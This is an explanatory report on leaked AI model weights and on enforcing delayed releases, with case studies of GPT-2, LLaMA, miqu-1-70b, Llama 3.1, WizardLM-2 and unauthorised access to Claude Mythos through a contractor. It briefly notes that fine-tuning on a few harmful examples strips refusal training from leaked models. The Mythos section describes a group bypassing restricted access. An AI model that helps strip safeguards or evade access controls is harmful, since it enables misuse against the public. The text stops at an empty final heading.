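# Weight leaks and the enforcement of delayed AI model release

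## What is a delayed release, and why do leaks matter to it?

In a delayed release, a developer finishes an AI model but waits before making it public. The developer may choose to wait, or a law or agreement may require it. In the meantime, the developer and its chosen partners test the model, fix faults and prepare for its likely uses. Delay matters most for models that the developer plans to release in full as downloadable files, because it can't take the files back once people have them. The delay lasts only as long as everyone who already has a copy keeps it private. Someone with a copy leaked Meta's LLaMA in March 2023, and the same happened to a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

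### What a person with the weights can do

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them. During training, the developer's computers adjust the weights until the model does its task well. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the weights as the parameters that define how a model behaves, and stresses how many resources training takes. Copying the finished weights takes almost no resources, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

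Most users never handle a model's weights. They type into a web page, or their software sends requests through a programming interface (an API), and the model runs on the developer's servers. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, treats the web page and the API as separate steps on a six-step scale from fully closed to fully open. This section calls both "hosted access" because the weights stay on the server either way, which is what matters for leaks. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Many people call such models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that most of these releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline.

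A company that hosts a model can watch how people use it, limit how many requests they send and close their accounts. It loses these controls once the model file is on someone else's machine. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that users can then run the model on their own hardware without the developer seeing what they do with it, and can share the file over peer-to-peer networks even if the developer objects.

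People who have the leaked weights can also alter the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new examples. This costs a tiny fraction of the original training. Tse and colleagues, summarising earlier experiments, report that a small number of harmful examples is enough to undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. An attacker can prompt the model to write these examples instead of collecting them.

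A model's size offers some protection by limiting who can run it, but it does little to limit who can copy the file and send it on. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in August 2026, has 320 billion weights. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives 217 GB as the minimum for running it and calls the hardware hurdle brutal. Tse and colleagues write that a professional team can strip out the safeguards and publish the altered version, which less skilled people then download.

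### Who has a copy during the delay

A holder is any person or organisation that has the weights before publication. A leak occurs when someone publishes or transfers the weights without permission. It can start with a holder or with a thief who has broken into a holder's systems, so a delay's exposure to leaks depends largely on the number and kind of holders. Delays take several forms, and their exposure varies considerably.

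The strictest form of delayed release is a waiting period in which only the developer's staff, and any contractor or cloud company that stores the file for them, have copies of the weights. The period runs for a fixed time from the model's completion, or from the developer's notice to an authority, until the date when the developer may release the weights. If a government reviews the model during the wait and asks for the weights, its reviewers will also have copies.

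Under staged access, the developer gives the model to selected people first and to wider groups later. If the developer does this by sending the file, every recipient has a copy of the weights, which makes this the form of staged access most prone to leaks. Solaiman judges selective downloads unreliable as a technical barrier, because researchers share things within their own circles and the developer cannot fully monitor whether a recipient has sent the weights to someone outside the list. She still thinks the barrier is worth having, since it makes sharing harder. Some proposals would have someone other than the developer choose the recipients. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) contains a plan for a neutral "staged release board", partly so that auditors need not fear losing early access if they publish unflattering results. That would make the testing more honest,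 but the developer would no longer choose the people who could leak its model.

In theory, a developer can avoid the problem by offering hosted access first and publishing the weights later. The public can then try the model for weeks without receiving a copy. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, started this way in 2022, but Solaiman reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. Users of a hosted model get only its outputs, so the leaked copy presumably came from someone who had the file by another route. Hosting keeps the weights from users of the service, but it doesn't prevent leaks by other people who have them.

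The last kind of delay is the defender-first window, in which chosen security teams have a model before the public does. GLM-5.3 is the clearest recent case. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai wrote that the model's hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai reported a score of 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, up from 24.4 for the previous version. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai would hold the weights back for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. The weights appeared on Hugging Face, the main public site for such files, on 28 August.

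Z.ai contributed to the framework by Tse and colleagues, which describes how the company released GLM-5.3. According to the company's account, it gave wider access and offered the API, and finally released the weights, only after vetted security partners had evaluated the model "in controlled settings". That phrase does not specify whether the partners received the weights or used a copy hosted by Z.ai. This matters more to the risk of a leak than anything else in the arrangement, because any partner with the weights could have published them early, while a partner using a hosted copy would first have had to break into Z.ai's servers.

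Some restrictions on access are not delays. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Z.ai's temporary guardrails with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Those companies have set no date for making the weights public, so a theft would also harm them but would not cut short a planned delay.

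### GPT-2, the first well-known case

Delaying a model's release as a safeguard became widely known through GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. OpenAI announced it on 14 February in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It declined to release the full model, which had 1.5 billion weights, and published a much smaller one. It feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online and automate spam and phishing. In May, OpenAI replaced the refusal with a release schedule, which it called staged release.

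In this staged release, OpenAI gave the public successively larger models, while selected partners got the biggest ones before everyone else. It therefore combined a waiting period with a form of staged access.

| 2019 | Largest size open to the public | Share of the full model | Who had larger sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million weights | 8% | OpenAI |
| May | 355 million | 23% | OpenAI and partners in AI and security research |
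| August | 774 million | 50% | OpenAI and its partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | (none left to withhold) |

(OpenAI's first posts gave 117, 345 and 762 million for the three smaller models.)

OpenAI wrote that the stages would give people time to assess the models, discuss their effects on society and evaluate the impact of each release before the next. Its later report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), describes the intervals as time for risk and benefit analyses as the models grew. Four research groups did much of the outside work. Cornell University studied how readily people believe machine-written disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use GPT-2. The University of Oregon built tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin measured how well statistical methods could detect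 text from fine-tuned versions of GPT-2.

During the nine months, OpenAI learned more about the risks of release and built a partial tool against misuse, but it did not find a fix. In the Cornell surveys, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version, and OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to publish. The Middlebury group showed that fine-tuning could make GPT-2 generate propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, which it considered too low for use on its own. In August it had said a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy. By November it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse".

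In February 2019 the digital-rights group EFF argued that OpenAI's release strategy could have been much better, whether or not OpenAI was right to withhold the model. EFF also warned against hinting at dangers without backing them up.

In August OpenAI reported that nobody had yet publicly released a model with GPT-2's full 1.5 billion parameters, though it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It also reported that teams at Hugging Face, the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had adopted similar staged approaches for their own models. By November others had released larger models, but OpenAI kept to its schedule, mainly to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

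The pressure on this delay came from replication. OpenAI had foreseen that in February, when it wrote that some researchers could reproduce its results and that its strategy would only limit how many did so at first. The delay worked for a time because competitors who could have ended it chose not to. We can learn little from this case about what happens when someone who has the weights wants them released. A delay can also lose its point without a leak, if someone else publishes an equally good model.

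### What the time is for, and what enforcement means

What people hope to gain from a delay has changed little since 2019, though models have become far more capable. The first aim is time to test the model. If it can find vulnerabilities in software, the software's maintainers also want time to patch them before attackers have the same tool. Defenders more generally want time to learn how the model behaves and build their own tools with it. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a developer's statement from July 2026, describes investing in the readiness of the surrounding "ecosystem" through staged releases and support for defenders.

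How long a delay needs to be depends on the danger. Solaiman notes that no standard period exists and that serious research into a system's social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years. Two weeks may be enough for a security partner to probe a model and for its developer to tighten the safeguards. But Anthropic warned in a statement on open-weight models that defending against an engineered pandemic virus would take years even in the best case, citing the Operation Warp Speed vaccine programme. If Anthropic is right, a short delay for a model that could help create such a virus would be mostly symbolic, whether or not the weights leaked.

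A leak harms some of these purposes more than others. It doesn't undo patches that engineers have already finished, but it removes much of the value of testing, because the results can no longer stop the release. In August 2019, OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, could still change its plan to publish the full version. Tse and colleagues likewise want developers to suspend or postpone a release when a model crosses one of their red lines. A leak may also give the public a worse version of the model. If someone had leaked GLM-5.3 on the first day of its two-week delay, the public would have received it without any hardening Z.ai added afterwards. Fine-tuning can remove such hardening, so its absence would mainly affect ordinary users and protection against casual misuse.

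Enforcing a delay involves three tasks. The first is to prevent premature publication, meaning any publication of the weights before the permitted date, whether by a leaker or the developer, on purpose or by accident. The second is to detect it. A file on a public website is easy to notice, but the developer may see no trace of a copy that one researcher sends privately to another. The third is to punish whoever did it, which requires knowing who that was and having a law or contract to enforce against them.

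OpenAI and Z.ai each set their own delay, so either could have changed the date and broken only its own promise. When a government or an agreement between companies sets the date, someone must monitor the developer too. A developer could publish the weights early and blame an unknown leaker, and it would be hard to tell apart from one whose weights really were stolen.

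## What happened when LLaMA and a Mistral model leaked?

Four years after GPT-2, Meta sent the weights of LLaMA, a stronger language model, to far more outsiders than the few partners with whom OpenAI had shared GPT-2. Within a week, someone had posted a link to the weights on a public message board. A Mistral model leaked ten months later, and the company's chief executive said the leak came from a customer.

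### Meta's release to approved researchers

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. The accompanying paper, *LLaMA* (2023), reports that the 13-billion version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on most benchmarks. It also reports that the largest version performed about as well as the best models of the day, including Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion. Outsiders could afford to run the smaller models. According to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*, the 13-billion version could run on a single A100, a data-centre graphics chip that cost a few dollars an hour to rent.

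Meta chose staged access by download for LLaMA. Its *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) promised access "on a case-by-case basis" to academics, people in government and civil society organisations, and industry research laboratories. Meta limited the licence to noncommercial research use, partly, it said, to prevent misuse. It announced no date for a wider release, so the restriction was open-ended and the leak did not cut short a waiting period.

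Applicants filled in a Google form. According to the instructions on Meta's code page, *LLaMA*, approved applicants received an email with a signed link, a web address containing a code that Meta's server would accept, and pasted it into a short download program. A May 2023 New York Times story, reprinted in the NZ Herald, describes people giving Meta an email address and downloading the files once the company had vetted them. After that, the licence was the main restraint on sharing the files.

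Meta published the number of requests for access to LLaMA but not the number it approved. When it announced LLaMA's successor in July 2023, Meta (2023) reported more than 100,000 requests for the first model. Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (2023) attributes the same figure to Meta. In December, The New York Times (2023) reported that Meta had released LLaMA to 4,000 researchers outside the company and that the 100,000 requests soon followed, but it gave no source for the 4,000. Meta may have approved more people later, and it may not have reached 4,000 by the day of the leak, so we don't know how many people had copies when one leaked.

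### The torrent on 4chan

The Verge dates the LLaMA leak to Friday, 3 March 2023, when someone posted a torrent of the models on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download a torrent also pass pieces of the files on to others, so no central server has to host them. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* gives the same date. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* puts the post on Thursday evening, Indian time, which would make it 2 March. Either way, Meta's restriction had lasted about a week.

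According to Analytics India Magazine, the poster used the name "llamanon" and posted in a long-running thread where people tried out chatbots for role-play. Someone then proposed adding the torrent link to the instructions on Meta's GitHub page for LLaMA, where anyone may suggest changes. The title recommended the torrent to "save bandwidth", and the proposal included the Google form that Meta's applicants had to fill in, which the magazine took as a joke mocking the approval process. A second proposal linked to another set of weights.

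The leaked LLaMA files were genuine. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer who had Meta's official copy, compared it with the leaked files for The Verge and found that they matched. The leak also appears to have been complete. The Verge mentions only the models with 7 and 65 billion weights, but Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, offered a faster download of files that he found to be identical to the torrent's. His project page lists all four sizes and gives a total of about 235 billion bytes, which is what four models with 118 billion weights in total should take up at two bytes per weight.

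Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described the LLaMA leak as the first of a major technology firm's proprietary model. The earlier Stable Diffusion leak involved a start-up that was about to publish the weights anyway.

Meta did not deny the leak. In a statement to Vice, the company said it shared models with researchers so they could help evaluate and improve them, and that it still believed its strategy balanced responsibility and openness. It conceded that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". The company would not answer The Verge's questions about whether the files were authentic or where they came from.

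### What is known about the leaker

Whoever made the torrent left Meta's download program in it, with a working link to Meta's server. In an interview with The Verge, whose transcript he posted as shawwn (2023), Presser said the torrent was going to take more than 16 hours, so he looked through the files that had already arrived and found the link. He used it to download the weights directly from Meta at 220 MB per second, and he was experimenting with the models about half an hour later.

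Presser told his Twitter followers about the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours. He then spent 90 minutes copying the files to a storage service that doesn't charge for downloads, and switched his download program to the new copy. His announcement passed 140,000 views, and he assumed that thousands of people got the weights that way.

The link is the best evidence about the source. It makes a break-in at Meta unlikely, since the copy evidently came through the company's normal distribution. Presser did not think that the leaker worked at Meta, and he expected the company to find the person by comparing the link in the torrent with its list of links sent out, though he was guessing at how that system worked. Analytics India Magazine writes that Meta had put in the code specifically to catch leakers. Meta has not confirmed this, and signed links have a more ordinary use, letting a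 server check that a request is authorised.

Even a perfect match would have given Meta only the name of an applicant, who could have passed the link to the person who posted on 4chan. Meta's phrase about circumventing the approval process could describe either a false application or an honest applicant who later broke the terms. Meta has never publicly named a leaker or announced a lawsuit against one. We can't tell whether it looked for the person, or found them and dealt with the matter privately.

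### What people did with the weights

Presser recalls an initial consensus on Twitter that LLaMA's output was terrible. He traced the problem to the sampler in the program Meta had supplied for running the model. The sampler picks each next word from the probabilities the model calculates. Meta's settings allowed too much randomness and had no penalty for repetition, so the model kept repeating itself. Presser published a corrected version by 7 March. He then judged the results close to those of the best GPT-3 model, based on trying prompts rather than on measurements.

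Others worked on making the models run on cheaper machines, mostly by quantising them, or storing each weight at lower precision. One user reported on Presser's project page that he was running the largest LLaMA on one A100 for $1.50 an hour. Presser had thought it usually required eight of those chips. Analytics India Magazine reports that people ran a LLaMA model on a single gaming graphics card, and that one researcher ran the smallest LLaMA on an ordinary desktop processor at several words a second.

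On 11 March the programmer Simon Willison argued in *The Stable Diffusion moment for Large Language Models* (simonw, 2023) that LLaMA had shown that language models could run on consumer hardware. A day later someone had the model working on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, with 4 GB of memory. Willison still doubted that people would build on LLaMA for long unless Meta relaxed its licence, and he expected a race to produce a fully open model.

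It is hard to say how much of this depended on the leak. Presser's mirror and his first experiments plainly did, and so did the setup guide that 4chan users wrote. But some of the best-known software contained no weights. Georgi Gerganov's llama.cpp, the program that got LLaMA running on laptops, requires users to load their own copy of the model. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI site, mentions a builder who described his copy as a legitimate download. Most people who posted about such projects didn't mention where their weights came from. The leak clearly increased the number of people who could try the software, and it meant that nobody had to wait for Meta's approval.

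University groups had less need of the torrent. Researchers at Stanford fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA to follow instructions, creating Alpaca. They put a demonstration online and published their training data and code, but asked Meta for guidance before releasing any weights. A team led from Berkeley soon built a chatbot, Vicuna, and published only the differences between its weights and LLaMA's, citing Meta's licence. Users needed the original LLaMA files to reconstruct the model, but anyone who had downloaded the torrent had those files too.

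The most detailed reports of harmful output that spring concern the Stanford system. According to the NZ Herald, Stanford researcher Moussa Doumbouya got it to give instructions for disposing of a body and to write in support of Hitler's views. In a private chat with colleagues, he compared public release to leaving a grenade where any shopper could pick it up. Stanford took the demonstration down, and Tatsunori Hashimoto, the professor in charge, said his group had become increasingly worried about misuse outside research. This is weak evidence about the leak, because Meta had meant to serve groups like this one, and the public demonstration did not depend on anyone else having the weights.

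Early opinions about the leaked copies differed. Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, told people to expect a lot of personalised spam and phishing. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had written that people kept predicting a wave of malicious use of language models, but that there seemed to be no documented cases. The Verge quoted both views within days of the leak, too soon for either to draw on what people did with LLaMA.

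### Takedown notices, then Llama 2

Meta told reporters that it would not give up its open research practices (Fortune, 8 March 2023), but it was also trying to get the files off the web. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face staff member osanseviero wrote that Meta had asked the site to remove a user's LLaMA page, and invited both sides to explain themselves in public. Vice quotes nearly identical wording but places the notice on GitHub.

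On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a takedown notice, a copyright holder's demand that a website remove material, about Presser's download project. OpSec Online, a contractor that signed for Meta, asked GitHub to cut off access and take "appropriate actions" against the account holder. It also claimed that most of the copies other users had made of the project infringed to the same extent, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 projects. These projects offered a program for downloading the weights, but the torrent worked without GitHub or Presser, so the notice could make LLaMA harder to find but could not recall it.

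Before Meta sent the notice, Presser had written on his project page that using someone else's private link might technically be illegal, but that Meta would risk its reputation among researchers if it went after people for trying out what it advertised as open source. The notice is Meta's only publicly known action against an identifiable person, and Presser had redistributed the files, not leaked them.

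On 18 July 2023, four and a half months after the leak, Meta released Llama 2 for research and commercial use. Meta no longer selected the recipients and let anyone download the weights for free, though according to Axios, an acceptable use policy forbade uses such as harassing or defrauding people.

Meta's staff disagreed about open release before the leak, so the leak did not necessarily force the company's hand. The New York Times reports that Meta's researchers in Paris had wanted to release the first model as open source, but the legal and policy teams objected, reminding colleagues of the uproar over hate speech on Meta's platforms. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, warned Mark Zuckerberg that an open approach could attract regulators who were already targeting the company. According to the Times, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had "always argued" for publishing code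 so that outsiders would improve it. The research-only release looks like a compromise between the two sides, though the Times does not call it one.

The leak probably helped those at Meta who favored open release, because it let the public try the model in a way the lawyers would never have approved. Fortune (2024) reports that LLaMA caught on with developers after it leaked, because it was free and as good as the best, and that LeCun and Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental research group, wanted a wide release for the next version. They believed this would improve the model faster and at lower cost. Two US senators saw the leak as a reason against wide release and wrote to Zuckerberg in June to demand answers. Neither Fortune nor the Times quotes anyone at Meta saying the leak was the reason for Llama 2's release, so its influence is only inferred from the order of events.

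### The file called miqu-1-70b

The second leak involved Mistral, a Paris company that Guillaume Lample, one of the LLaMA paper's lead authors, co-founded after leaving Meta in 2023. Mistral quickly became known for releasing weights by posting torrent links on X with almost no explanation, but it kept its strongest model at the time, Mistral Medium, on its own servers.

Around 28 January 2024, an unknown user uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b, which had 70 billion weights, to Hugging Face. It came only in quantised versions, the most precise of which used about five bits per weight. That version took up around 45 GB, compared with 140 GB at the usual 16 bits, so a powerful home computer could run it, though slowly.

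The uploader did not say where the model came from, and users began to guess. Many took the name miqu to be short for "Mistral quantised". The page recommended the prompt format that Mistral's models used, and people who put the same questions to miqu and Mistral Medium got very similar answers. Some concluded that Mistral Medium had leaked. Others thought an outsider had trained Llama 2, whose largest version also has 70 billion weights, on Mistral Medium's answers, which would explain the resemblance without a leak. Still others suspected Mistral of planting the file for publicity, which was conceivable because the company had launched its earlier models by posting unexplained links.

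Enthusiasts who ran quick tests of miqu generally placed it near Mistral Medium. One reported that only GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, beat it on EQ-Bench, a test of how well a model judges emotions in a dialogue. These results were impressive partly because a quantised copy usually does somewhat worse than the original.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, answered the guesses on X on 31 January. He wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model that Mistral had "distributed quite openly". A watermark here is a hidden mark that lets a company recognise its own model. He added that Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2 to start work with a few selected customers quickly, which means it continued training Meta's published weights on its own data. The main training, he wrote, had finished on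 the day Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, which was 27 September 2023.

Mensch's account explains more of the clues than the rival theories do. It explains the prompt format and why the model matches Llama 2 in size, and it would also explain the similar answers if Mistral trained both models on similar data. He did not identify the file as Mistral Medium. He also did not say that the watermark had led Mistral to the customer, though many readers thought he had. Mistral could have recognised the model from its answers alone and found the employee by asking its customers.

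Mistral did not publicly demand that the file be removed. Mensch commented on the file's Hugging Face page, suggesting that the uploader might consider crediting the company. Users kept copying the model. Some converted it back to a higher-precision format, which made it easier to fine-tune and merge with other models but did not restore the detail lost in quantising. The original full-precision weights never became public. Mistral has announced no legal action against the employee or the customer, and no court case has come to light.

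### How the two leaks differ

| | LLaMA | miqu-1-70b |
|---|---|---|
| Holder who leaked | Probably an approved applicant, or someone that applicant gave the link to | An employee of an early-access customer, according to Mensch |
| Number of holders | 4,000 researchers in all, according to The New York Times; number on the day of the leak unknown | "A few selected customers"; no figure |
| Terms | Published noncommercial research licence | Private agreements, if any; never published |
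| Time to leak | About 7 days after the announcement | At most about 4 months after the main training ended |
| What got out | All four models, as Meta distributed them | Quantised copies only |
| Means of tracing | The download link left in the torrent | A watermark, according to Mensch |
| Company's response | Closed the link, sent takedown notices | Confirmed the leak, asked for credit |
| Known consequence for the leaker | None | None |

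The two times in the table are hard to compare because they start from different events, so they are not evidence that customers keep a model secret for longer than academics do. Meta began giving out LLaMA on 24 February, so the leaker had the files for about a week at most. Mistral's four months start at the end of training. Mistral has not disclosed when its customers received the model, and the employee may have had it for most of that period or for only a few days.

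The more important difference is who held the weights. Meta approved strangers who had applied through a form. Mistral dealt with a few companies that had a commercial reason to stay on good terms with it, but an employee with no such reason could apparently get the file. Counting customers therefore understates how many people could leak a model, which took only one copy in both cases. Neither company has published how many people had access.

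The leakers seem to have had little to fear. Nobody outside Meta knows who leaked LLaMA. Mistral's chief executive said a customer's employee had leaked its model, and responded with a mild joke. The customer may have disciplined the employee privately, since employers rarely publicise such things. Mistral also had less to lose than Meta, because the model was old by its standards and it had better ones to sell. For Meta, the leak did harm that the table doesn't show. Stella Biderman, who directed the research group EleutherAI, told The Verge that ignoring the terms of a good-faith release would make companies and researchers more adversarial and future releases harder.

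The evidence for the first leak is also much better than for the second. Outsiders verified LLaMA's files against the official copy, saw the torrent being shared and used the link to Meta's server until it stopped working. The figure of 100,000 requests comes only from Meta. For miqu, outsiders can confirm the upload date, the file's size and format, and its resemblance to Mistral's hosted model. Mensch is the only source for the claims about the early-access customer, the employee, the watermark and the model's age. Mistral has published neither the watermark nor a way to check for it, and no customer has come forward.

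The theory that Mistral leaked the model itself has not been definitely refuted, but the motive is weak. Mistral could publish weights under its own name whenever it liked, and it got plenty of attention when it did. Planting this file would have meant going without credit for several days and then admitting that a model it had supplied to customers was built on Meta's.

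## By what routes do weights get out early?

LLaMA and miqu both seem to have leaked from outsiders to whom the developer had given a copy. Other models have reached the public early through the developer's own mistakes, through companies preparing for launch day, and through theft. The evidence for these cases ranges from a company's own admission to little more than rumour. Few leakers have been publicly identified, so the route is often inferred from who had the file at the time.

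### Approved researchers and customers

A single approved researcher can leak a model's weights by breaking the access terms. LLaMA is the best-known example, but the same thing probably happened earlier with the image generator Stable Diffusion, in August 2022.

Stability AI ran a hosted test of Stable Diffusion in which more than 10,000 people were making 1.7 million images a day, but they received only the images. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* also opened a "first stage" of release to researchers, who could download the weights from Hugging Face once approved. The copy that appeared on 4chan therefore probably came from one of these researchers, although nobody has shown this publicly.

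The version number of the leaked weights could help to identify their source. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the researchers had version 1.3, while the company recommended that the public use version 1.4, which had a little more training. A leaked copy of version 1.3 would suggest that the leak came from the research release. Neither Solaiman nor the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, records which version leaked.

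The timing is also uncertain. The catalogue dates the incident 17 August 2022, and *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (Willison, 2022) dates the public release 22 August. By those dates, the leak came five days early. Solaiman's figure of 12 days between the hosted release and the leak fits only if hosted access began around 5 August, and Stability AI's announcement doesn't say when its test began. The catalogue's date may also refer to the first abusive images rather than the leak.

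Stability AI's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, called the leak "unfortunate", according to a TechCrunch article of 24 August that Mind Matters (2022) quotes. The article describes several 4chan threads of generated pornography, including fake nude pictures of celebrities. The model came with a filter for such images, but users could switch it off. By the time the article appeared, anyone could download the model legitimately and use it in the same way, so the leak brought this misuse forward by some days at most.

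Customers who run a model on their own machines are in much the same position as the researchers. A bank or a defence company may want this arrangement to use the model without sending confidential data to anyone else. The known case is the leak of Miqu, which Mistral blamed on a customer's employee.

### The developer's own staff and contractors

A developer's employees need access to the weights to train, test and serve the model, and an employee could publish them on purpose. But most public cases involving staff concern carelessness with passwords and similar credentials, which can let outsiders use a private model without giving them its weights.

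In one such case, KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that a member of technical staff at Elon Musk's company xAI had exposed a key for xAI's programming interface in code on the public site GitHub. Philippe Caturegli, of the security consultancy Seralys, first publicised the exposure. The key gave access to private language models that xAI appeared to have customised for working with internal data from SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter, but the weights stayed on xAI's servers.

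Using contractors extends access to people whom the developer did not hire and may never have met. The most prominent recent case involved Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to selected organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could test and secure their own systems. This was a defender-first window, but Anthropic set no date for publishing the weights afterwards.

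SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report of 21 April that a small group in a private online forum had been using the model without permission. The group had gained access on the day Anthropic announced the limited release, 7 April according to ETV Bharat's *Mythos Compromised?* (2026), and had used the model regularly since. It relied partly on the access of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Bloomberg's source supplied screenshots and a live demonstration, and claimed that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models.

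Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. The group reportedly avoided hacking tasks, partly to escape notice. That claim comes only from Bloomberg's source, who has an obvious interest in making the group look harmless.

The group gained access to a copy running in someone else's environment, and none of these reports claims that it obtained the weights. Anthropic could therefore end the group's use by cutting off its access once it knew. Fortune's headline, which called this a leak of the model, is misleading.

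The case is still bad news for anyone planning a defender-first window, because restricted access failed on its first day, through a firm that evaluates models. The unauthorised use went on for two weeks before it became public, and *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) said on 23 April that the group reportedly still had access.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the breach "was bound to happen". Anthropic had limited Mythos to about 40 companies, but Lindner estimated that thousands of people inside them could use it. He is an outsider, and Anthropic has not published a figure. He also said that if a random forum could get in, China already had. He gave no evidence for this, and a hostile government that did get in would probably keep quiet.

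### Partners preparing for launch day

A large open-weight model often works from its first day on several cloud services, on more than one maker's chips, and in the free programs people use to run models at home. The companies and volunteers who maintain these systems have to prepare before the release. Some can work from a description of the model's design or a small dummy version. Others want the real weights, to check that their systems give correct answers at an acceptable speed, and they get the file shortly before everyone else, when interest in the model is highest.

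Meta's Llama 3.1 is the case people usually cite. Its largest version has 405 billion weights, and the licence on Meta's *Llama-3.1-405B* (2024) gives 23 July 2024 as the release date. NewBeeNLP, in *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta’s Newest LLM*, reports that early on 23 July, Chinese time, a user said the model had leaked on 4chan. A page on Hugging Face had appeared earlier and vanished, apparently because its owner had not made it private in time. The download from archived links was about 764 GB, roughly the size expected of a complete model with 405 billion weights.

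The source of the leak is much less clear. Longport, an investment site, traced it to a GitHub page belonging to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. But Longport describes the exposed material as evaluation data, meaning the model's test scores. If that is right, there were probably two separate leaks, one of a cloud partner's test scores and one of the weights. The scores would suggest that Microsoft had tested the model or received Meta's results before the release, but they don't show that the weights leaked from Microsoft. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither establishes who put the weights on 4chan.

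The leak did Meta little harm because it brought the release forward by only about a day, but it shows how a launch can expose weights. Someone has to upload hundreds of gigabytes to a public site in advance and keep them hidden until the agreed hour. Until then, the main barrier may be one privacy setting, and enthusiasts who know that a model is coming watch for new pages. Under a rule that required a wait of several months, a developer could avoid most of this exposure by sending the files to partners only in the last days of the wait.

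### Accidental publication

Some weights get out because the developer publishes them by mistake. No outsider has to break a promise, and the person responsible may be authorized to handle the file. A clear example is WizardLM-2, which researchers at Microsoft Research Asia put online in mid-April 2024 and Microsoft removed a few hours later.

On 16 April the team apologised for having "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a check for abusive or harmful output. In a post reproduced in Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024), it explained that it had not released a model for months and did not know the new release process. An employee cited in a press report, which is quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*, said that Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board must approve every model before publication. The researchers could evidently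 upload the files without that approval, so in practice the rule worked only if the team remembered it.

404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported that several people downloaded the model before Microsoft deleted it, then uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. One of these copies, Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, was still online in July 2026, with 9,808 downloads in the previous month. Its page lists 141 billion weights and an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows free reuse. Under a rule that set an earliest release date, Microsoft's release would count as premature publication by the developer, not as theft or a breach of confidence.

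Shortly before Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Nano on 15 December 2025, an employee accidentally uploaded the parent of the intended folder to Hugging Face. A reader spotted it and the news reached Reddit, as Winkler reports in *Innovative and almost completely open-source*. News of the model got out, but the folder may not have contained finished weights, so a weight leak is not established.

Details about models also leak without the weights. OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). In one of the example prompts in *Introducing gpt-oss*, OpenAI tells the model that details about it "have leaked onto the internet in the last couple days" and asks it to work out a feature of its own design. The prompt mentions only details and doesn't explain how they leaked.

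Anthropic had two accidents of this kind in 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that a security lapse left information about Mythos in a publicly accessible database before the company announced the model. According to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), Anthropic also published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming assistant, through a packaging error. Neither accident released any weights, but publishing weights involves similar steps to publishing software, so a similar mistake could release them.

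### Theft by outsiders

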